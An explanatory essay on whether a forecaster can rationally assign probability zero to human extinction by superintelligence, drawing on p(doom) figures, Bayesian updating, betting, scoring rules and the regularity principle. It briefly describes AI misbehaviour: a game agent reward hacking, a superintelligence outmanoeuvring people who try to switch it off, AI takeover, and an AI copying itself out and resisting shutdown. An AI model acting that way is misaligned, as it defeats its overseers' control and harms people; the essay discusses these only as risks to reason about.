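# Whether to assign probability zero to human extinction by superintelligence

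## The question and the range of answers

A superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some people who build AI, and many who study it, think a future superintelligence could kill every human. Others think this fear is groundless, and a few of them put the probability of extinction at zero. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. Published estimates from well-known people in the field range from 0 to above 99%.

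People who object to assigning zero need not think the risk is high. They think zero is indefensible whatever the correct probability is. Public argument tends to conflate three claims: that the probability of extinction is above zero, that it is large, and that it calls for action. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a sound argument for the first may give no support to the other two.

The fear starts from the difficulty of giving an AI the goals we intend. Engineers train AI systems towards a measurable target instead of writing out everything they want, and the target can differ from what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program circled a lagoon to collect them, on fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours in a comparable way would need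 energy, materials and space to pursue them, and people use all of those. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of this for some two decades, wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else (quoted in the magazine Arc). People would presumably try to switch such a system off, but on this view they would probably lose to something that plans, invents and persuades far better than they do.

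Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation from the worried camp of how motive and ability would lead to the death of the last person. The complaint is fair, and it applies more strongly to extinction than to loss of control, because a machine could take charge of the world without killing everyone, or even anyone.

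### Terms

The word "superintelligence" is disputed. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that it treats intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through people to a machine with "perfect omniscience". He argues that any real system solves some problems well and others badly, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the ordinary sense in which OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3, and the expectation that later models will at some point surpass people. The definition above partly supports Alexander's view, because a machine could outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking and still have to run experiments. The need to experiment may well limit how quickly such a machine could do things, but it does not make the word meaningless.

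Human extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. If AI systems permanently governed the planet while eight billion people lived in comfort, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Writers do not always keep to this distinction. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of "existential risk", to mean only extinction by AI.

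A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1, so a credence of 0.1 means 10%. "p(doom)" is an informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online discussions among people who like to put numbers on their beliefs, and it spread in 2023. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others also count the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

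How much this matters is easiest to see in one person's answers. Paul Christiano used to lead work at OpenAI on alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In a podcast interview in the spring of 2023, which Fortune (2023) reported, he gave "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Around the same time he published a fuller list:

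- 46% that humanity would somehow irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI;
- 22% that AI systems would take over, meaning that they would end up governing the world without sharing our values;
- 20% that most humans would die within those ten years, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes such as more destructive wars.

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so he expected roughly half of all takeovers to kill most people. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, so the 11% is not quite a probability of extinction. He also warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit. A headline writer could have presented any of these numbers as his p(doom).

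The period matters as much as the outcome. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a project in which AI programs do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A longer period contains the shorter one, and every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's credences about AI must line up like this:

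P(extinction within ten years) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) ≤ P(extinction ever) ≤ P(existential catastrophe ever)

Suppose someone expects superintelligence around 2060. She might put the probability of extinction at 0.1% within ten years, 5% by 2100 and 8% ever, and the probability of permanent loss of control at 0.2%, 15% and 25% over the same periods. These estimates are consistent. If she gave either outcome zero probability of ever happening, she would also have to give it zero for the two shorter periods, but a zero for the next ten years would not constrain her estimates for the longer ones.

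Some estimates are also conditional. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a probability of 50% if someone creates a superintelligence. A person who agrees with Irving but thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone ever will would get an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

### September 2026

For years, this question was argued mainly among specialists. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In the post, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone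 by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two days later, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026).

It is unclear why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the case in 2014, and finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic. Harford wonders about the timing, soon after an AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many people suspected marketing because, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares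 to the public. Coxon had denied in the thread itself that it was a stunt. Whatever the cause, senators were soon arranging briefings, and Gowers, a mathematician, had to throw away a half-written post on the subject and start again.

The figures changed as they spread. Scribner told readers that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is true, but it leaves out nearly everything Hubinger had claimed, since a one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words correctly but then restates them as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens his ten-year period to about four years. The mix-up is understandable, because Coxon had written of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next decade, but it changes the claim. Marcus denies in his headline that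 AI will kill all humans by 2030, and he could be right about that without refuting Hubinger's estimate, which covers the years up to 2036.

### Who gives what figure

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | by March 2024 | 0 | "Doom", with no definition and no period |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, formerly at Meta | April 2024 | below 0.01% | Doom, "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out"; no period |
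| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher and Nobel laureate | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | All humans dead within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | above 10% | All humans dead within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, whether or not people die; no period |
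| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | about 2025 | 99.5% | Doom; no period |

Andreessen wrote "p(Doom) = 0" in his profile on X, next to "E/acc", the label of a movement for faster technological progress. He had already dismissed the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity as "a profound category error", in an essay that AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) summarizes. The profile line may express allegiance to the movement more than a considered estimate, but it remains the plainest public statement of a zero probability from anyone prominent in the industry.

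LeCun is often grouped with Andreessen, but he puts the probability at no more than one in ten thousand, rather than at zero. In a later remark that Scribner reports, LeCun calls any guess a wild one and says only that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is vaguer than his earlier ceiling and may be higher, depending on how likely one thinks nuclear war is.

Hinton's 10% is an endorsement of Hubinger's estimate. Ball recounts that Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire, the presenter of the BBC programme *Newsnight*, on 9 September 2026 that the estimate was "not unreasonable". Harford quotes his caveat that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A month earlier Hinton had given CNN a figure of 10 to 20% and described all such figures as gut feeling. In 2024 he had said that his own reading of the arguments put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered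 it to 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree. His differences with LeCun and with Hubinger's more pessimistic colleagues may therefore partly reflect how much weight each gives to the others' views.

Christiano's 22% estimate is for a takeover, and his more recent remarks are also about control. On joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of a superintelligence if anyone built one before alignment became more reliable, and that most people could then die, according to Axios. He gave no probability or time frame for either outcome, and the death of most people would not be extinction.

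Lists of p(doom) figures hide such differences. Shendruk defines the term as the probability of human extinction and then enters Amodei at 10 to 25%, although the 25% that Amodei gave in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly". Her entry for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is ">0%", which is useful here because it rules out zero and commits him to nothing else. At the other end of the scale, Arc puts Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares at "above 95 percent", but the claim they argue for in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional on someone building superintelligence.

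### Three meanings of "no risk"

Most people who rejected the warnings in the autumn of 2026 did so in words rather than numbers. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, for example, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) tells readers that they need not panic. A sentence like that title can express three quite different positions.

It can mean a probability of exactly zero, as in Andreessen's profile.

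Probability zero can also mean a negligible probability, one that is above zero but that a person treats as zero when deciding what to do. In 2023, the American software engineer Grady Booch compared the chance of doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to one corner and suffocate him. Physics permits this because the molecules move at random, but it is so unlikely that nobody takes precautions against it. LeCun's one in ten thousand is far larger than the chance Booch described. Deciding whether it is small enough to ignore when everyone would die requires a judgment about how to act, as well as an estimate of the probability.

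Someone who says "zero" may instead be refusing to give any number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models behind their guesses. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues similarly that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. These objections are serious, and they apply equally to Hubinger's 10% and to 0%, because 0% is also a number and has no better data behind it.

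People who decline to give a probability may still take the risk seriously. In Shapira's podcast episode *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, the programmer Casey Muratori declines to state a p(doom) but takes the arguments for doom seriously. Gowers agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

Some critics are hard to place. Ball writes that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger lies in how they frame the subject and not in the probabilities, which puts him nearer to the people who refuse to give a number, although his title looks like a flat denial. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". In 2024 he said that he was very sceptical of human extinction but that an AI incident killing one or two per cent of the population did not sound implausible, so his position is not that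 AI poses no risk.

People make two arguments that count only against a probability of exactly zero. The first is that anyone who says zero is claiming that superintelligence could not cause extinction in any way, including ways nobody has thought of, and so bears the burden of proof. The second is historical. *Homo sapiens* once shared the earth with other human species, including the Neanderthals, and all of the others are now extinct. If human species have died out while a more capable one spread, it is hard to maintain that this cannot happen to any human species.

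## What a probability of exactly zero commits a forecaster to

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a billion will behave on most days like someone who puts it at zero, but only the first can raise that probability in response to evidence.

### Evidence

Statisticians revise a probability in the light of evidence with Bayes' rule, which dates from the eighteenth century. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is:

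odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A person's prior is her credence before she takes the evidence into account.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of one in a billion (0.0000001%, a figure one participant in a forecasting study gave). She then sees three pieces of evidence, each 1,000 times more likely if superintelligence will cause extinction than if it will not. If the pieces are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one piece to predict another, the three ratios multiply to a billion. Her odds rise from 1:999,999,999 to almost exactly 1:1, a probability of about 50%. A forecaster who started at zero would stay at zero after seeing the same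 evidence, because multiplying odds of zero by a billion still gives zero.

| Prior | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 99.999% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row starts from LeCun's upper bound. Two such pieces of evidence would move someone who held that probability from dismissal to near certainty, but no amount of such evidence would move someone who meant Andreessen's "p(Doom) = 0" literally.

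Evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 1,000 is rare, and evidence about AI seldom comes in independent pieces. Two alarming experiments by the same laboratory may share a flaw, in which case the second raises the odds by far less. In practice, someone who assigns extinction a probability of one in a billion might be very hard to persuade, but not impossible.

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to give probability 0 or 1 only to statements that logic settles, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because otherwise even samples brought back by an army of astronauts could not change his mind.

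If machines began killing people in large numbers, anyone who now assigns extinction a probability of zero would presumably abandon that estimate the same day. But Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero at zero, so they could not reach their new credence by updating. Either zero was never their credence, or they would have to replace it with a different prior, which amounts to admitting that the zero was a mistake.

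A forecaster who gives a claim probability zero can raise it within the rules of probability only if she learns something else to which she had also given probability zero. The textbook definition of the probability of A given B, P(A and B)/P(B), doesn't cover this case because it has no value when P(B) is 0. But Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that several theories treat conditional probability as basic, so that it has a value even then and the claim can become probable.

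This is little help with extinction. The evidence that would change people's minds, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers and resisting attempts to shut it down, consists of ordinary observations that hardly anyone would rule out in advance. When P(B) is above zero, the escape closes:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B) ≤ P(A) = 0

so P(A given B) must be 0 as well.

### Bets

Many philosophers connect a credence with a betting price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the standard account, on which a person with a credence of 0.3 in an event should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Someone whose credence is zero should be willing to sell the ticket for nothing. She then loses £1 if the event happens and gains nothing if it does not, so selling can leave her worse off than refusing but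 never better off. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives this as a reason to call her credence irrational.

John Kemeny and Abner Shimony published versions of the argument in 1955. It is weaker than the usual Dutch book argument, in which someone with inconsistent credences accepts bets that together are certain to lose money. The seller of the free ticket might lose money but isn't certain to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* raises the question of whether that is so bad.

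It looks worse once there is something to gain. Suppose a forecaster with credence p can win g pounds if the event does not happen, and must pay L pounds if it does. Her expected gain is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

When p is zero, the possible loss L drops out of the calculation, so the forecaster should accept the bet for any gain, however much she stands to lose. For the chance of winning a penny, someone who puts p at 1% should risk at most 99 pence, and someone who puts it at one in a billion should risk at most just under £10 million. For someone who puts it at zero, there is no limit.

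A sceptic can answer that people are free to decline bets, and that they refuse ruinous ones for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Easwaran replies more carefully, suggesting that a credence should commit a person only to bets at prices strictly better than break-even. At exactly break-even, a consideration other than expected value can decide, such as the fact that one side can only lose. Under this rule, someone who assigns probability zero doesn't have to give tickets away, but she is still committed to selling them for a penny, because a penny is better than break-even.

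Easwaran is not troubled by the implication that someone who gives a loss probability zero should accept the bet however large the loss. He considers an example from Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, in which a person accepts a penny on condition that she will be tortured if she turns out to be wrong. Easwaran objects that the example would also count against credences just short of certainty. When the stakes are moderate, he finds it quite plausible that she should accept the bet. He seems right that reactions to the lurid versions mostly reflect fear of disaster. Still, zero differs in kind from one in a billion, because only zero makes the size of the loss irrelevant.

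A person who gives extinction probability zero and decides purely by the usual theory of expected value has no reason to accept even a free and perfect safeguard against it. In *Staying Regular?*, the philosopher Alan Hájek compares an offer of nothing with an offer of a million dollars if a dart lands on one exact point of a line. Hitting that point has probability zero, for reasons explained below, so both offers have an expected value of zero. Hájek would take the second offer because he might win and cannot lose, and he concludes that the usual theory needs repair.

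Nobody could collect on a bet that pays out in the event of extinction, so a sceptic can safely promise a billion pounds whatever he privately believes. To make the bet serious, he would have to pay first, for example £100 now in return for a larger sum if humanity still exists in 2036. Someone who assigns extinction a probability of zero should accept any repayment that covers ordinary interest and the risk of default.

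### Scores

Forecasting sites grade their users with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. Two rules of this kind are in wide use:

- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative.
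- The Brier score is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It measures loss, so lower is better, and for a single yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 1.

The two rules score a forecast of zero very differently. The last two columns of this table give average scores for an event whose true chance is 1%.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score if the event happens | Brier score if the event happens | Average logarithmic score | Average Brier score |
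|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.98 | −0.056 | 0.0099 |
| 1 in a billion | −20.7 | 1.00 | −0.207 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 1.00 | minus infinity | 0.0100 |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event probability zero scores minus infinity if it happens. Gneiting and Raftery allow a score of minus infinity in their theory only in this case. If the event does not happen, a forecast of zero scores 0 and a forecast of 1% scores −0.01, so the forecaster gains almost nothing by choosing zero over 1%.

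Under the Brier score, the same mistake is barely visible. The average Brier scores in the first and last rows come from

- forecasting 1%: 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099
- forecasting 0: 0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0² = 0.0100

A forecaster who reports q when the true chance is p gets a Brier score that is worse by (p − q)², on average, than if they had reported p. If the true chance is one in a million, reporting zero worsens the expected score by a trillionth of a point, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions.

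The scoring argument against zero therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule, and the logarithmic score may seem too harsh. Under it, someone with 10,000 excellent forecasts and one failed zero would rank below someone who had answered 50% to everything. The Alignment Forum's page on *scoring rules* also warns that forecasters who expect a logarithmic score may be tempted to be overcautious. But only forecasters who insist on zero risk the infinite penalty, and they could avoid it by saying one in a billion, which would barely lower their score if the event didn't happen.

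Neither rule deters forecasters from assigning zero to extinction, because nobody would be left to score them. If a forecaster believes that the probability of extinction by 2100 is 10%, reports that figure, and people survive, her logarithmic score is ln(0.9) = −0.105. If she reports zero and people survive, she gets a perfect 0. If people do not survive, she gets no score either way. She therefore does best by reporting zero whatever she believes, so a rule that rewards honesty on ordinary questions rewards false confidence on this one. The Brier score has the same defect. Whenever anyone can check the results, the forecasters who said zero will rank highest, but their ranking will not be evidence that they were right to be so sure.

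### "It has never happened"

A forecaster can't justify a probability of zero by pointing out that humanity has never died out and no AI has ever killed everyone, because an event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero.

The classic treatment is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. Suppose that an event has some fixed but unknown chance of occurring in each trial, and that before the first trial every chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. If the event has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

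(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not occurred in n trials has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of occurring in the next one. This is about 8% after 10 trials and 0.1% after 1,000, and it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Critics ridiculed the calculation, although Laplace had added that anyone who understood what causes day and night should be far more confident than that.

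The rule does not prove that the probability of extinction is above zero, because it starts from the assumption that extinction is possible. In effect, it adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. Someone who says zero is denying that assumption. Under another starting assumption, the estimate equals the observed frequency, s/n, which would be zero here. But when s is 0, the calculation behind that estimate breaks down because the probabilities it produces do not add up to 1.

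It is fairer to the sceptic to suppose that a person starts out 50% sure the event is impossible and otherwise reasons as Laplace did. Each trial without the event makes her more confident that it is impossible, and after n such trials her probability that it happens on the next one is 1/(n + 2)². That is 0.7% after 10 trials and about 0.01% after 100. Her probability can get close to zero quickly, but it can reach exactly zero only if it was zero before she saw any trials.

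There is no record yet for superintelligence, so n = 0 and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, which reflects only the assumption that all values of the probability are equally likely. Counting the years humanity has survived gives a much larger n, but none of those years included a superintelligence. Any species now alive would also have an unbroken record of survival, however high its risk of extinction had been.

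### Possible events with probability zero

The case against zero has so far relied on regularity, the principle that a rational person must give every possibility a probability above zero. Cromwell's rule states the same idea as practical advice. Hájek lists Rudolf Carnap, Leonard Savage and David Lewis, who helped shape the modern theory of rational belief, among those who have suggested or defended regularity. Hájek himself thinks it is false, and good examples support his view.

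Suppose an infinitely fine dart is equally likely to land in any two regions of a board with the same area. Easwaran argues that the probability of it landing exactly on the vertical line down the middle is below 1/10, because the line lies inside a strip one tenth as wide as the board. The line also lies inside a strip one thousandth as wide, so the probability is below 1/1,000, and so on for strips as narrow as one likes. Zero is the only ordinary number that fits, yet the dart could land on the line. The same reasoning gives every vertical line probability zero, and the dart has to land on one of them.

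An event can have probability zero and still be possible. The probability that a fair coin lands heads n times in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the probability that it lands heads forever is smaller than every positive number, and is therefore zero. But if someone could toss a coin forever, that sequence would be no less possible than any other. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry gives a more everyday example, in which a person knows nothing about how a coin is weighted and spreads her credence evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. Her credence that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, but her credence that it is exactly 0.5 is zero. She thinks the coin may well be nearly fair but gives probability zero to its being perfectly fair, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

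Lewis and another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, tried to defend regularity by drawing probabilities from a larger set of numbers. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed a number system containing infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The dart could then have an infinitesimal probability of hitting the line, and no possibility would have to have probability zero.

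Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help with the coin. In his example, one person tosses a fair coin every second forever, and another person does the same with a second fair coin, starting one second later. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.

1. The second coin goes through the same process, only starting later, so the probability that it always lands heads is also x.
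2. From the second toss onwards, the first coin's tosses match the second coin's one for one, so the probability that all of those land heads is x too.
3. The first coin always lands heads only if its first toss is heads, which has probability 1/2, and all its later tosses are heads, which has probability x.
4. So x = x/2, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero. This holds for infinitesimals as well.

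In *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, Howson (2019) rejects the claim that the sequences match in the way Williamson needs, and the dispute continues. Even if Howson is right, regularity has other problems. According to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, a regular probability can change when one shifts or rotates the set of outcomes, which is odd if the outcomes are places where a dart might land.

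Hájek describes an arms race in which defenders of regularity add infinitesimals and opponents respond by throwing the dart at a line that itself contains infinitesimal distances, so that a single point again has probability zero. He credits the philosopher Alexander Pruss with a proof that opponents can always win by making the set of possibilities large enough, at least in any theory that resembles the standard one. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* Hájek also argues that regularity conflicts with the standard theory of rational decision. Easwaran proposes giving probability zero to the dart hitting the line and keeping a separate record of what the person regards as possible. That record would include hitting the line but not a contradiction.

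Hájek and Easwaran are probably right that regularity, the principle that no possible event may have probability zero, does not hold universally. But the exceptions do not cover a forecaster who assigns zero to human extinction by superintelligence.

The usual examples of possible events with probability zero, such as a dart landing exactly on a given line, involve infinitely many alternatives and an outcome specified with infinite precision. The death of the last human at one exact instant may well have probability zero too. Extinction by 2100 covers every instant before then and every way a superintelligence might kill people, so it resembles a region of the dartboard rather than a line. A region has probability zero only if it has no area or if something keeps the dart out of it, and a forecaster who assigns zero to extinction would have to show which of these applies. Pruss (2021), in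 *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that endless tosses and perfectly continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice, though some other zero-probability cases do. He argues that scientists can handle those cases with ordinary probabilities chosen to preserve "enough" regularity, the principle that every possible event has a probability above zero.

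The exceptions also don't support a sceptic who wants to claim that extinction is impossible. Someone can assign probability zero to the dart hitting the middle line and still think it could, so a zero of that kind doesn't rule extinction out.

Hájek allows another exception, in which a person regards something as possible but assigns it no probability at all, not even zero. He cites philosophers who hold that people cannot assign probabilities to their own free choices while making them. On that view, the head of an AI company who is still deciding whether to build a superintelligence may have no probability for building it, and so perhaps none for the consequences. This gives some support to declining to state a p(doom), but it doesn't support stating a p(doom) of zero.

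### Which kind of possibility

Regularity applies to whatever is possible, so what it requires depends on what "possible" means. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is epistemically possible for a person if nothing she knows rules it out.

Almost everything is logically possible, including human extinction by superintelligence, so a rule against assigning probability zero to any logical possibility would be far too strict. Hájek points out that "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, and anyone may still give it probability zero.

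Physical possibility is closer to what people argue about. No known law of nature forbids a machine that thinks better than people do or guarantees that some people will always be alive. But Booch's oxygen molecules could also gather in one corner without breaking any law, so physical possibility doesn't show how likely an event is. Physical impossibility doesn't by itself justify a probability of zero either, because it does not depend on what anyone knows. If some undiscovered law made superintelligence impossible, extinction by superintelligence would be physically impossible, but that law would not justify an answer of zero from anyone unaware of it. Similarly, the *Dutch Book Arguments* entry describes a person who has no idea whether a certain statement is a truth of logic. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable for her, although the statement is either necessarily true or not.

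The rule therefore needs something like epistemic possibility. Evidence can sometimes rule out a possibility in this sense and so justify a zero. Someone who has watched a die land on six can assign zero probability to its having landed on five, unless she allows for having misread it, as stricter followers of Cromwell's rule would. To justify a zero for extinction, the sceptic would need to have learned something that rules it out as firmly.

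This version has a loophole, which Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* illustrates with the claim that no asteroid hit the earth in 400 BCE. Suppose we know this in the everyday sense. An impact is then incompatible with what we know, so the rule would let us be completely certain that there was none, although our evidence is clearly not that good. A sceptic might likewise say that he simply knows AI will not kill everyone. If the rule refers to what a person believes instead of what she knows, it becomes weaker still, since the sceptic could satisfy it just by being sure enough.

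Applied to probability zero, Tang's solution is that a person may give an event zero only if reasoning alone, without observation, shows that the event could not happen while she gave it zero. She may therefore give zero to her own non-existence, because she has to exist to give anything a probability. A thinker may also give zero to Hájek's example, the possibility that no thinking thing exists. The rule does not allow zero for the asteroid hitting, because a person could give that zero even though the asteroid had hit.

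A forecaster who gives human extinction by 2100 probability zero could be wrong, even though extinction would leave nobody to notice the error. His existence in 2026 guarantees that humanity is not extinct in 2026, but not that it will survive until 2100.

Tang concedes that the dart is still a problem for his rule, which forbids assigning it a probability of zero even though zero looks reasonable. He suggests that theorists should find a way to represent certainty separately from probability 1, and then apply the rule only to certainty. A person could then give the dart zero probability of hitting the line without being certain that it will miss. The sceptic could treat extinction the same way, but he would still have to explain why it resembles a line rather than a region. If he means that extinction is certain not to happen, the rule still applies to him.

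## The burden-of-proof argument and its objections

People who make the burden-of-proof argument say that a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at zero owes a reason for it and has not given one. They accept that she may turn out to be right.

### Court, debate and probability

Whoever bears the burden of proof must support their claim or lose the argument. Courts need this rule because a jury has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If it fails, the defendant goes free, even if he has proved nothing. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that her version of events is more likely than not.

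How much proof a court should demand depends on the cost of its mistakes. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury that puts the probability of guilt at p should convict only if

10 × (1 − p) < p

which holds when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A jury that is 80% sure of guilt should therefore acquit. The prosecution has lost for want of proof, but the jurors still think the defendant probably did it.

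Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, held that the burden of proof depends on what each person has asserted. Someone who puts forward a thesis has to argue for it when challenged. Someone who merely doubts the thesis has no such duty unless they assert the opposite.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that people apply the legal idea of a burden of proof too readily to ordinary argument. A court needs a threshold because it has to act, but people arguing about what is true can raise or lower their credences without having to reach one. On this view, most of what people call a burden of proof is a low prior, which means that the less likely a claim is at the start, the stronger the evidence for it must be.

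In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used "burden of proof" in roughly this way. Someone who says her start-up will be the next Google has to start from the tiny share of start-ups that become anything like Google, then explain what makes hers different. Karnofsky applied the same test to his own claim that this century has a 15 to 30% chance of being the most important in history. After allowing for what is already unusual about the present, he arrived at a prior of about 1 in 1,000. To get from there to 15%, he would need evidence about 176 times likelier if this century is the most important than if it is not.

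Karnofsky also describes a forecast based almost entirely on how long and how hard people have tried to build human-level AI. It gives an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and anyone who starts from those figures needs far less evidence to reach a high probability. Both starting points concern the arrival of powerful AI rather than extinction, but they show that the size of the burden of proof depends on the prior, and reasonable people can choose different priors.

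### The argument

The argument against zero has four steps:

1. Anyone who asserts something owes support for it.
2. "The probability is zero" asserts that every route to human extinction by superintelligence is closed.
3. Nobody has shown that every route is closed.
4. So the claim of zero is unsupported, whereas "the probability is above zero" needs only one route to be open.

The duty in step 1 applies to everyone who asserts a probability. Someone who says "above zero" must give some support, though very little, and someone who says "10%" must give much more. Gold, who wants people to stop giving figures altogether, asserts no probability and so has none to defend.

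Step 2 follows from how probabilities combine. If a list of routes covers every way extinction could happen, then

largest P(route) ≤ P(extinction) ≤ sum of all P(route)

A sceptic can assign zero probability to extinction only if she assigns zero to every route to it. If she rules out nine of ten routes but gives the tenth a probability of one in a million, her probability of extinction must be at least one in a million.

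Step 4 does not commit the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, though it resembles an argument that something is true because nobody has disproved it. The conclusion is about credence. A route is "open" here if nobody knows enough to rule it out, and a credence above zero implies no more than that. The step would be fallacious if "open" meant that a superintelligence really could kill everyone by that route, because failing to rule out a route does not show that it is possible.

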